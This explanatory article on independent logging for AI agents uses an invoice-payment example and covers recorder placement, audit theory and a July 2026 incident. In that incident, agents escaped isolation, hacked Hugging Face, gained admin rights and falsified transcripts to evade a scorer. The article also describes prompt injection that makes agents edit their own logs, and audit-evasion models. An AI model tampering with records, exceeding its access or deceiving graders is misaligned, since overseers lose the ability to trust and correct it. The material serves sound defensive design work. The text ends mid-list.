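# Independent logging for AI agents: records the agent cannot change or suppress

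## How agents run in containers and what a log records

In independent logging, a program outside an AI agent's control records what the agent does. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools with little supervision, for example to edit files, run commands, send mail or move money. A log is a list of records, each describing one event. Operators of computer systems have kept logs for decades to find faults and reconstruct break-ins, and most methods for logging agents come from that practice. Agents add a new difficulty because they choose their own next steps and may have enough access to the machines they run on to alter their own logs.

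### The agent's loop

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers' invoices. The agent has three tools: one reads the accounts department's mail, one queries the ledger (the company's record of its suppliers, their bank accounts and what it owes them), and one sends payments through the bank. On Tuesday 17 November 2026, the agent pays £8,400 for an invoice from a supplier, Marlow Paper. Marlow Paper's account number ends in 2291, but the money goes to an account ending in 7746.

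The model itself cannot send money. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces text, some of which is a request in a fixed format. Another program, the harness, calls the model, runs the tools named in those requests and returns the results to the model. The programmer Simon Willison defines a tool as a function that the harness makes available to the model.

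Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The same steps fit the invoice agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt: the operator's instructions, a description of each tool, and the task, which here is to pay the invoices that arrived today.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), the model generates further tokens, and these become text again.
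3. The response is either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments. For a payment, the arguments are the amount, the account and a reference.
4. If the response is a request, the harness carries it out.
5. The harness adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again.

The loop runs until the model produces a message with no tool call. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of calls, according to Bolin. Codex labels each request with an identifier and repeats it on the result. This helps anyone reading the log match results to requests, since a model can ask for several calls at once.

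The model only produces text, so everything the agent does to the outside world passes through ordinary code. That code is usually the harness, which makes the harness an obvious place to write log records, but the drawback is that the harness is part of the agent. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and sends the developer's program an account of what ran.

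The agent's prompt is working memory and cannot serve as a log, even though every request and result is added to it. A model can take in only so many tokens at a time, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to stand for the whole. The agent's closing message cannot serve as a log either, because the model generates it and could write "I have paid today's invoices" whether or not the payments went where they should.

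### Containers, pods and nodes

On servers, the harness often runs in a container. Every operating system has a kernel, the core program through which all other programs reach files, memory and the network. A container is a process or group of processes that the kernel isolates from the others on the same machine. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as giving each application a separate view of the operating system. A container starts from an image, a package of the application's own files, and relies on the host machine's kernel for everything else. Containers on the same machine therefore share a kernel, whereas virtual machines normally each have their own.

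Operators treat containers as disposable. To change a running one, they destroy it and start another from a new image, so any data that must last has to be stored elsewhere, as Chandramouli and colleagues point out. Doing this by hand for hundreds of containers would be impractical, so operators use a program called an orchestrator. The best-known orchestrator is Kubernetes, an open-source system whose terms are now widely used.

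Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a node as a machine that runs containers, and a cluster as a set of nodes plus a control plane that manages them. The control plane includes an API server, which receives requests such as "run this application", and a scheduler, which picks a node for the work. A program called the kubelet runs on every node and makes sure that the right containers are running.

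The smallest unit Kubernetes manages is the pod, which Kubernetes' *Pods* defines as a group of one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. A pod's containers always run on the same node, share one network address, and can reach each other as if they were programs on a single computer. Most pods hold one container, but some hold a helper beside the main one, known as a sidecar. Pods, too, are disposable. If a node fails, Kubernetes can put a replacement pod on a healthy node.

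Containers in a pod share files through a volume, a directory that more than one container can open. The pod's configuration specifies which volumes appear in each container and where. According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, how long a file such as a log lasts depends on where it is stored. Files that a container writes to its own disk space are lost when the container crashes. The simplest shared volume, the emptyDir, survives a crash, but by default every container that mounts it can read and write the same files, and Kubernetes deletes them when the pod leaves its node. Other kinds of volume outlast the pod.

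The invoice agent runs as one pod with one container, and the harness runs inside that container. The model runs on its provider's servers, and the mail server, the ledger and the bank are also elsewhere on the network. The harness holds the passwords and keys for all of them.

### What one record contains

NIST, in its catalogue of security and privacy controls, lists six things that an audit record must establish: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or objects involved. A useful record of the payment to the wrong account might look like this:

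| Field | Content | Item in NIST's list |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 10:42:07.318 UTC | When |
| Place | Invoice agent's pod, node 12 | Where |
| Identity | Run 5531 of the agent, started by the accounts department's daily schedule | Source; identity |
| Action | Send payment, call 88 | Type of event |
| Arguments | £8,400 to the account ending 7746, reference Marlow Paper 3107 | Identity of the objects involved |
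| Result | Bank accepted the payment | Outcome |

NIST asks for time stamps in Coordinated Universal Time or with a stated offset from it, and warns that coarse time stamps can leave the order of events in doubt. An agent can make several calls within a second, and it matters whether this one looked up Marlow Paper in the ledger before or after it sent the money.

Identity is harder to record, because naming the agent that acted is only part of the answer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes chains in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which calls a tool. Tallam argues that existing authorization systems tend to reduce such a chain to its most recent caller. A log can lose the earlier links in the same way. The bank's own records would probably identify the company's access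 key, but not the person or agents behind the request.

Arguments and results are the fields most likely to be missing from a log of tool calls. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes the data programs emit about their own operation, covers tool calls in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still marked as in development. The conventions require the type of operation and recommend the tool's name and the call's identifier. Arguments, results, prompts and model outputs are opt-in because they are often large and sensitive. With those defaults, the log would show that the payment tool ran at 10:42 without an error, but not the account number.

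The worry about sensitive content is fair, because a full log of the invoice agent contains suppliers' bank details and the text of other people's mail, and everyone with permission to read the log can read those too. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access rules, and putting only a reference to it in the record. That seems the better compromise for a tool that moves money, since an investigator can do little with a payment record that doesn't name the payee.

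### Debugging logs and audit logs

Leaving out the arguments makes more sense in a debugging log. Programmers read one to learn why a program is slow or why it crashed, and a sample of events is often enough. Ordinary Kubernetes logging suits that purpose. A program prints lines of text, and the node saves them to a file. By default, according to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*, the node starts a new file at 10 mebibytes and keeps at most five files per container. When a node evicts a pod, for instance because memory is short, it also deletes the pod's logs. The same page advises operators to store logs separately from pods and nodes, with an independent lifetime, but Kubernetes does not supply that storage.

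An audit log is a log that an organisation keeps as evidence of who did what and when. Old entries must be kept at least until a retention period ends. NIST expects organisations to justify their choice of events to log as adequate for "after-the-fact investigations of incidents", and to protect the records and the logging tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion. Tallam distinguishes audit records from ordinary logs by their readers, describing an audit record as evidence for "the auditor, the regulator, and the incident responder", and says that a compliance label does not turn an ordinary log into one. Both kinds of log can describe the same event, but they differ in what the operator promises about completeness and safekeeping.

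Kubernetes also has an audit log, which records requests to its API server but is easy to mistake for a log of the agent. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that a policy file sets how much the server records about each request: nothing, the metadata, the metadata and request body, or all of that plus the response. Without a policy file, it records nothing. With a suitable policy, the log would show that somebody had replaced the invoice agent's image at 9:55 that morning. It would not show the payment, because the harness sends payments to the bank without going through the API server.

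### Hashes and message authentication codes

Most methods for detecting a changed record rest on two tools from cryptography.

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length, whether one record or a whole file, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who recorded the hash of a log file yesterday can therefore hash the file again today to check whether it has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a person who alters the file can also compute its new hash. The check is therefore useful only if that person cannot replace the old hash. A hash also doesn't reliably hide its input. For example, a computer can hash all hundred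 million possible eight-digit account numbers and look for the match.

A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key. A program computes a short tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), from the key *k* and the message *m*, and stores it with the message. Anyone who holds *k* can recompute the tag and compare it with the stored one. Someone without *k* cannot produce a valid tag for an altered message, even after seeing many valid pairs of messages and tags. But checking a tag requires the same key as making one, so anyone who can verify the log can also forge it. Digital signatures avoid this by using a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. NIST gives signed hashes as an example of how to protect audit records.

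### What an investigator would ask

Kubernetes introduces its audit log with seven questions that an administrator should be able to answer from it, among them what happened, who initiated it and on what it happened. Somebody looking into the Marlow Paper payment would have more particular ones:

- What amount and account did the model request, and what did the harness actually send to the bank?
- Where did the account number ending in 7746 first appear?
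- Did the agent query the ledger for this supplier before it paid, and what came back?
- Who or what started the run, with which instructions, and which versions of the model and the harness were in use?
- Did a person approve the payment?
- Has the agent paid anything else into the same account?
- Does the log contain every call of the run, in the form in which it was first written?

The explanation depends largely on where the number first appeared. If it came in an email announcing new bank details, someone has probably deceived the agent with a fraud that also works on human clerks. If the ledger returned it, the ledger is wrong and the agent paid as instructed. If neither the mail nor the ledger contained the number, the model generated it. If the model's request had the correct account, ending in 2291, the fault lies in the harness, the payment tool or the bank. Tallam observes that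 the risk with agents often lies in sequences of steps that are each permitted. Here the agent is supposed to read mail, query the ledger and pay bills, so the investigator needs a record of the whole run, in order.

These explanations imply different repairs and different people at fault, yet in the log they can differ by a single field. If someone changed the ledger's recorded answer from 2291 to 7746, whoever maintains the ledger would appear to be at fault instead of the agent. Closer reading would not reveal the change, because an altered entry can look exactly like a genuine one.

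## Why an agent should not keep its own record

The simplest way to log the invoice agent is to have the harness write each tool call to a file in its own container. This takes a programmer a few lines of code, but the agent may then be able to change or delete the file. The case against this design rests on three premises:

1. A log matters most when the agent has made a mistake, when somebody else has taken control of it, or when it has pursued aims of its own.
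2. Whatever the agent's process has permission to write, it can still write in those situations.
3. A record that its own subject can rewrite is only testimony, worth as much as the agent's word.

If the premises hold, a log the agent keeps itself is least reliable when the company most needs it, so something outside the agent's control should make and keep the log.

Whether the agent can access the log file depends on its tools, because the model itself only produces text. If it has tools only for mail, the ledger and payments, it cannot open the file. But suppose suppliers start sending invoices in compressed folders, and the company adds a tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) so that the agent can unpack them. If those commands run in the harness's container under the harness's user account, they have the same access to files as the harness, including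 the log.

### A full disk, a planted email and an agent with its own aims

Suppose the container's disk fills up and the agent can't unpack the next invoice. It looks for large files that nobody seems to need, finds an old log and deletes it. The agent is honest and may even mention the deletion in its closing message. The lost records may well be ones that somebody wants, because disks often fill up when something has gone wrong, for example when a payment tool fails and retries thousands of times, logging every attempt. The premise about permissions holds completely, since the operating system checks which account is deleting the file, not why. "Testimony" fits less well, because the entries the honest agent leaves alone are accurate. But an investigator who finds the file missing can't tell whether the agent was freeing up space or hiding something.

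Now suppose a fraudster sends an email with new bank details for Marlow Paper and includes text meant to steer the model. Language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are reading. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that making models resist such manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future, and that security has to hold even when the model is compromised. The company urgently needs the log to find the email and stop further payments to the account ending in 7746. The fraudster gains from every day of delay, and so has a reason to make the agent change the log too. If the agent complies, its request goes through the harness like any other, and the log then contains the fraudster's account of events, which is worse than the agent's.

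An agent with aims of its own might have learned in training to maximize the number of invoices it marks as paid, and so mark a doubtful one as paid. With no fraudster or suspicious email to trace, the log may be the only sign that anything happened. The agent could also change one field in the log and leave thousands of other entries accurate, so that the log would look trustworthy in a spot check. How often current models have such aims is disputed, but the full disk and the planted email are enough to justify a separate record.

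An agent's own record still has some value. An entry in which the agent reports its own mistake is usually believable, since an agent with something to hide is unlikely to invent one. A clean log is weak evidence, because innocent agents and agents that successfully hide misconduct both leave one. If one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, and a log the agent cannot alter reveals 99 per cent of it, a clean log lowers the chance of misconduct to about 1 in 100,000. If a misbehaving agent can instead clean its log nine times in ten, a clean log lowers the chance only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

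### How some existing agents protect their logs

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues compared AI agents with operating systems, likening the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, and the tools to the calls that a user's programs make to the kernel. Operating systems have long protected logs from users. On Linux, for example, an administrator can mark a file as append-only, so that programs can add lines but not change earlier ones. Most of the agents they compared, however, wrote their logs to an ordinary file, which a malicious tool or add-on could overwrite.

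Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that people run on their own machines: OpenClaw, the most popular; IronClaw, a version rewritten for security; Nanobot, which deliberately has little code; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Only NemoClaw protected its logs at all, and only partially. The researchers then tested whether someone who could only send messages to an agent could get its log altered. The attack worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed on Nanobot, which they ran with a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) that is off by default.

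The choice of model made little difference. Most of the tests used Qwen3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. The log test also succeeded in five of six new combinations, which paired OpenClaw and IronClaw with two Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5.5. This suggests that the weakness lies mainly in the agents' design and that a better-behaved model would not remove it.

The study does not show how often agents tamper with logs in normal use. The researchers mostly kept the default settings, allowed up to three attempts and counted one success as enough. The agents altered their logs because somebody asked them to, so the results are evidence about the planted email, not about an agent acting on its own aims. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the harness be able to write the log, and that the storage be append-only or reveal any alteration. This helps only if the tools run with fewer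 permissions than the harness, and in many of these agents they do not. The researchers monitored the agents from the kernel to find out what they had done, instead of relying on the agents' own logs.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with their records without any outsider asking them to. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got out, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate on its premises, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’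 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve as intended, and had found the answers by forbidden means. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, although OpenAI ran no such check. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

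OpenAI gives a different account in its technical report on the incident, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both accounts can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, but METR guessed that a grader would have read transcripts like those METR had. METR found that agents that reasoned about altering transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, and OpenAI also saw little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

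The investigators could not establish exactly when each action happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI's report dates the main events of the attack to the minute, such as the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. The uncertainty therefore concerns the order of the many smaller steps by hundreds of agents.

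METR could not show that the record was complete. It estimated that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because containers had been reset, and an unknown share ended too early. Some agents had also exchanged files through other services. METR looked for agents that had edited their stored transcripts and found none that had succeeded, but it could not rule out successful edits because agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after the period it was studying.

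Today's agents leave ample traces, but those traces still need protection. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) call METR's thorough report a silver lining of the incident and point to how much evidence there was: about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long and including the models' raw reasoning, and some 1.2 million fragments from the message board. OpenAI adds that the models were very explicit in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive. This evidence survived partly because it was kept outside the agents' containers, which is a reason to keep records there. Some agents noticed that they could edit or delete the logs inside their own containers, and concluded, correctly in METR's view, that those were not the logs that counted. If they had been the only logs, the investigators would have had far less to work with. Even a large record can have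 gaps. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access, mostly to have AI agents read the material, but this did not recover the activity missing from the record.

An agent may be the only source for why it acted, which is a good reason to include its account in the log, but not to let it keep the log. A recorder that watches payments would show £8,400 going to the account ending in 7746, but not the reason. METR could explain why agents joined the attack only because it had their reasoning. If the recorder saves the reasoning as the model produces it, and the agent cannot revise it later, an investigator can compare it with what the agent did and with any explanation it gives afterwards. The log should mark the reasoning as the model's account, because it can mislead readers. METR reports that the AI agents it used to read the transcripts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the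 agent they were reading about.

### Audits when the agent can hide evidence

The agents in the July incident expected an audit, so they tried to hide what they had done. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), published in October, presents an economic model of this response. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one. If it chooses the unauthorized action, it also decides how much to conceal. The company that trains the agent audits at random and sets the penalty for a detected violation in the agent's training objective. The agent knows how likely an audit is.

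A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let *g* be what the agent gains from the violation compared with behaving properly, *k* the cost of concealing it, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit detects the violation despite the concealment, and *S* the penalty. The violation is then worth

*g* − *k* − *p* × *d* × *S*

to the agent. To deter it, the company needs this to be zero or less for every method of concealment, which means that *p* must be at least (*g* − *k*) / (*d* × *S*) for each of them. A larger penalty allows rarer audits. But if some method brings *d* down to zero and costs less than *g*, no value of *p* or *S* is enough.

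Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gain from a violation is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. An audit detects an unhidden violation 80 per cent of the time. Partly hiding it takes 2 off the gain and lowers the chance of detection to 10 per cent, while erasing the evidence takes 5 off the gain and lowers the chance to zero.

| Share of runs audited | Worth if unhidden | Worth if partly hidden | Worth if erased | Agent's best choice | Chance of detection |
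|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.2 | 7.9 | 5 | Leave it unhidden | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 6 | 7.5 | 5 | Hide it partly | 0.05% |
| 5% | −30 | 3 | 5 | Erase the evidence | 0 |

Audits become five times as frequent between the first two rows, but the chance of catching the agent falls. This is one of Gans and Holden's main results. Stronger auditing deters some violations, but the agents that still violate hide more, so the company may catch a smaller share of them. The violation is always worth 5 if the agent can erase the evidence. If it could not, auditing 8 per cent of runs would be enough to deter it, or 0.8 per cent with a penalty ten times as large.

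Gans and Holden show that rare audits deter every type of agent under three conditions: the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the company can impose a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. When agents can easily erase evidence, the company has to improve the evidence, make concealment harder, or make violations less attractive, for instance by crediting an agent that stops when it cannot do a task. An independent log improves the evidence and makes concealment harder.

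*AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the model gives a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. The model assumes that the agent understands the odds and acts on them, but Gans and Holden note that a nominal penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its options. The model also applies only to an agent with its own aims. An agent clearing a full disk isn't weighing penalties, and a fraudster who plants an email doesn't care what happens to the agent in training.

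Gans and Holden also do not blame erasable logs for the July incident. They think the evidence of the main violation survived the observed attempts to alter it. They instead fault the penalty and the timing. A disqualified agent could lose no more than the credit for its task, and OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, so agents could try to learn how it worked. A company that protects its logs therefore still needs to improve how it trains and tests its agents.

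### Five separations

Vendors and programmers can mean many things by an "independent" log, so it is more useful to ask about five separations between the agent and the recorder, the component that creates the log records.

| Separation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Process | The recorder runs as its own program, so a crash in the harness does not stop it |
| Privilege | The agent's user account cannot stop the recorder or change its files |
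| Credentials | The agent has no password or key that gives it control of the recorder or the stored log |
| Storage | The log is on a disk or service where the agent cannot change or delete records |
| Administration | Whoever can reconfigure the agent cannot also reconfigure the recorder or the stored log |

A recorder that runs as a separate process and under the same user account as the agent protects the log if the harness crashes, but hardly protects it from the agent. On Linux, a program's permissions depend largely on the account it runs under, so the agent's commands could normally stop the recorder or overwrite its files. The recorder needs its own account, and the agent must not have administrator rights on the machine.

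A recorder with its own account may still send its records to a cloud storage service using the same access key that the harness uses to save invoices. If that key allows deletion, the agent can delete the log without touching the recorder. The company can prevent this by giving the harness a key with no access to the log and the recorder a key that can only add records. A similar problem arises when the agent and the recorder run in different containers but write to one shared volume. The company can solve it by putting the log on a volume that only the recorder can access.

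Administration is the easiest separation to overlook, and the other four depend on it. Anyone who can change which account the recorder runs under, which keys exist or who may delete old records can undo the other separations without breaking through any of them. For example, another agent that maintains the company's servers may be unable to edit the payment log but still able to install a new version of the recorder, replace a key or cut how long the company keeps records from a year to a week. These are all ordinary maintenance tasks, and the agent might do them in good faith, for instance to save disk space. The company can prevent this by giving control of the recorder and its storage only to people who do not run the agents.

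The people who run an agent shouldn't control its log either. The manager who runs the invoice agent may have to answer for the missing £8,400, so that manager shouldn't decide how long the log is kept. Auditors apply the same idea to people who handle money, and call it separation of duties. Separation also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes, because one team's bad configuration change is less likely to break both the agent and its log.

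The July incident shows that an agent's administrator rights can cast doubt on a record even if nobody has changed it. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the cluster running the service that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR found no sign that agents had succeeded in editing or deleting messages and thought it unlikely that they had altered the copy in any important way, but could not rule this out. Once an agent has had that kind of access, an investigator needs some other check on the records, such as a hash chain, which links each record to the one before. OpenAI concluded that companies need several overlapping, independent security controls and should expect models to attack those controls.

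Records kept by other organisations further separate the agent from the evidence of what it did. A 2026 draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes that every participant in an interaction produce its own audit records, with logging by an independent third party as an option. In the Marlow Paper case, the bank's records would confirm the amount and the account number even if the company had lost its whole log, but they would not show whether the agent had queried the ledger first.

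Independent logging costs money, and for low-risk work it may cost too much. An agent that suggests newsletter headlines and has no tools can reasonably keep its own log. There is little evidence about how much independent logging costs for agents. Pirch and colleagues describe the kernel monitoring they used as having minimal overhead, but that covers only the load on the machine, not storage or staff. A separate user account mostly needs setting up once, while separate administration needs a second person or an outside service, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper separations and add the others as the agent gets more access.

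An agent's access is a better guide to risk than its task. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI agent in training was given a task few people would have classed as high-risk, which was to complete a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet referred to files the agent could not reach, and according to OpenAI, the agent tried to break into an internal service to get them.

### The reference monitor

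A recorder can have all five separations and still miss what the agent does. Since the 1970s, security engineers have had a stricter standard for the reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every request for access. It must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to verify. The same requirements make sense for a recorder, though it logs requests and need not approve or refuse them.

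A recorder is tamperproof if the agent cannot alter it, its settings or its records. The five separations serve this purpose. No software is tamperproof against everyone, so a claim that a recorder is tamperproof should specify whom it is protected against. For example, a recorder may be safe from an agent with an ordinary user account but not from one that has found a flaw in the kernel.

A recorder is small enough to verify if people can examine the whole program and be confident that it does what it should. The need for such a small program is a strong reason to keep the recorder out of the harness. Even Nanobot, which its programmers deliberately kept small, has a core loop of nearly 6,000 lines, and OpenClaw collected more than 100 published security vulnerabilities within about five months of its release, according to Pirch and colleagues. A program that only receives an event, timestamps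 it and sends it to storage can be much shorter. But Pirch and colleagues observe that moving code out of the core improves security only if that code also has fewer privileges.

The same requirement rules out a language model as the recorder, because nobody can tell by inspecting a model what it will leave out. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A model can help people search a log because they can check its answers against the original entries, but if a model had written the log, they would have no original to check.

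"Always invoked" means that every action of the agent passes through the recorder, which engineers also call complete mediation. The invoice agent with its added shell tool fails this requirement. The harness's container holds the key to the company's bank account, so a shell command could in principle send a payment without using the payment tool. A recorder that covers only the payment tool would have no entry for that payment, however well the company protected the log. The company can fix this by moving the bank key out of the container and into a separate program that records every payment before sending it.

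## What can be recorded from each position

A program that holds the bank key can record every payment the invoice agent makes, but not the email that prompted it. A recorder elsewhere might capture the email but miss the payment. The company could put a recorder in any of five positions: inside the harness, between the harness and the model, between the harness and its tools, in the kernel of the node, or at the service that carries out the action, which here is the bank. Recorders nearer the bank are generally harder for the agent to avoid, but their records contain less about why the agent acted.

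### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes complete mediation among its eight design principles: "every access to every object must be checked for authority". For a recorder, this is the requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. Tallam extends the principle from access requests to every step of an agent's loop, starting when the agent forms a plan.

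Complete mediation always refers to a particular class of actions. The bank mediates every payment from the company's account but none of the agent's emails. A company that says its log covers everything the agent does should therefore list the kinds of action and explain what forces each one through a recorder. Payments have to go through the program that holds the bank key because the bank rejects requests made without it. An instruction in the prompt to use only the payment tool is not enough, because the agent can disobey it.

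### Inside the harness

A logger in the harness can record the most context, because the operator's instructions, the email, the model's reasoning, its requests and the results all pass through the harness, which can also link them to the run they belong to. Commercial tracing tools such as Langfuse and LangSmith record at this position, but only the events that programmers have chosen to report. If the harness runs a shell command for the model, the log may contain the command and the text it printed, but not the other programs it started or the files they changed.

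A harness can also leave its own decisions out of its records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor its own refusal. This or one other kind of refusal occurred in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The saved records contained nothing false and no sign of a gap. The researchers noticed the omissions only because they kept a second record outside the harness. They also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

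### Gateways before the model and the tools

A gateway is a program that receives requests and passes them on. Placed between the harness and the model, it can record every prompt and reply, including replies that the harness discards. It also receives the results of tool calls, because the harness adds them to the next prompt. If the run ends before the harness sends another prompt, the gateway has no copy of the last result.

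A model gateway cannot show whether the harness carried out a request as written. It also misses actions taken by a script the agent has already started, since the script needs no further replies from the model. The gateway records every model call only if the harness has no other route to a model. Dai and colleagues ensured this in 84 of their runs by confining each to a network whose only exit was the recording gateway. The model provider kept its own copies of the 708 calls in those runs, and every copy matched the gateway's record byte for byte.

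A gateway between the agent and its tools records what the agent asks the tools to do. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for sending requests to separate programs called tool servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, notes that MCP has no audit trail by default. But because the format is shared, one gateway can sit in front of many tool servers and record the tool name, arguments and result of each call. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven such gateways.

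The log should record the result of a call in more detail than "succeeded" or "failed". *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a recorder that distinguishes four outcomes: the call completed, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed midway. The recorder marks a crashed call as executed but unsuccessful. This is a sensible assumption for payments, because the bank may have accepted the money before the crash, and someone who read the crash as a plain failure might pay the supplier twice.

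A tool gateway does not record the model's reasoning or the use of tools built into the harness, such as a shell. Those tools are no longer a gap if the agent can act only through the gateway. *Governed MCP* (2026) presents a design in which the gateway runs with the kernel's privileges and the agent can reach the machine's services only through it. The gateway records each decision in less than a microsecond. If only payments need to be recorded, it is enough for the gateway alone to hold the bank key.

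### The kernel and eBPF

Programs open files, start other programs and send data over the network by making system calls to the kernel. A recorder that observes these calls can capture what a shell command does after the harness has started it.

On Linux, such recorders commonly use eBPF, which lets an administrator add small programs to a running kernel without changing the kernel's own code. The administrator attaches each program to a hook, such as a system call, and the kernel runs it whenever execution reaches that hook. Before the kernel accepts a program, its verifier checks that the program cannot crash the system and will always finish. The eBPF program passes the data it collects through shared memory to an ordinary program, which can write the log. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, loading a program normally requires administrator rights or a specific permission, so the agent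 should have neither. Because containers on a node share a kernel, one eBPF recorder can cover them all without running inside any of them.

For the Marlow Paper payment, system calls alone would show that a process opened a connection and sent data, but not the amount or the account number, because the process encrypts the data before handing it to the kernel. eBPF can also attach to the process's encryption library and copy the text before encryption. The recorder then needs a hook for each library in use, and it should remove passwords and keys from what it copies.

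Even if every operation passes through the kernel, a recorder there captures only the operations its programmers gave it hooks for. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) track processes and files with eBPF in *Agent-Warden*, but they do not yet cover memory-mapped files or io_uring, two alternative ways of reading and writing data. They plan to add both, and an operator can meanwhile block io_uring in the agent's container. Some actions also happen on other machines. When Anthropic runs a web search on its own servers, the operator's kernel handles only the traffic to and from Anthropic.

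### The service that receives the action

The agent cannot make a payment without the bank, and it cannot change the bank's record. But the bank may know only which key was used for the request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes this problem for MCP, where the receiving service checks the identity of the tool server but has no information about which agent sent the request or why. If three agents share a payment gateway, their payments could look the same to the bank. The company can reduce this problem by having the gateway include the run and call numbers in a field that the bank stores.

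Suppose the account number ending in 7746 came from an email, and the company has a recorder in every position, including a payment gateway that alone holds the bank key. The records of the £8,400 would differ as follows:

| Position | What the record contains | What it lacks | Could the agent pay without passing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Run 5531, the email, the model's request and the reported result | What shell commands do after they start | Yes, if a shell command can contact the payment gateway |
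| Gateway before the model | The email and the request, then the result if the harness returns it to the model | What the harness actually sent to the payment gateway | Yes, if a running script can contact the payment gateway |
| Gateway before the tools | Call 88, £8,400, the account ending in 7746 and the bank's answer | The email and the model's reasoning | No, because only this gateway has the key |
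| Kernel of node 12 | The process, the time and the connection to the payment gateway | The amount and account, unless the recorder copies the text before encryption | Not from node 12 |
| Bank | £8,400, the account ending in 7746, the time and the company's key | The email, and the run unless the gateway passes on its number | No |

If the company can run only two recorders, the two gateways are probably the best choice for this agent. Together they cover the email, the request and the payment, and neither relies on the harness's log being accurate. The kernel record is more important for an agent that mostly runs shell commands.

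### Connecting purposes to system calls

The kernel handles bytes, files and connections, while the harness handles stated purposes such as "unpack this supplier's invoices". Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, call this difference a semantic gap. In their example, an agent asked to tidy up some code reads a malicious web page and inserts a backdoor instead. The harness's log might show that a script ran successfully, and the kernel's log that a shell wrote to a file, but neither entry shows that the agent has departed from its task.

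AgentSight, their open-source tool, records both sides from outside the agent. It uses eBPF to copy the model traffic at the encryption library and to follow processes, files and network connections. An ordinary program then links each action to a reply from the model, using three clues:

- **Descent:** the process that acted was started by the agent, or by one of the agent's own processes.
- **Timing:** the action came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
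- **Content:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

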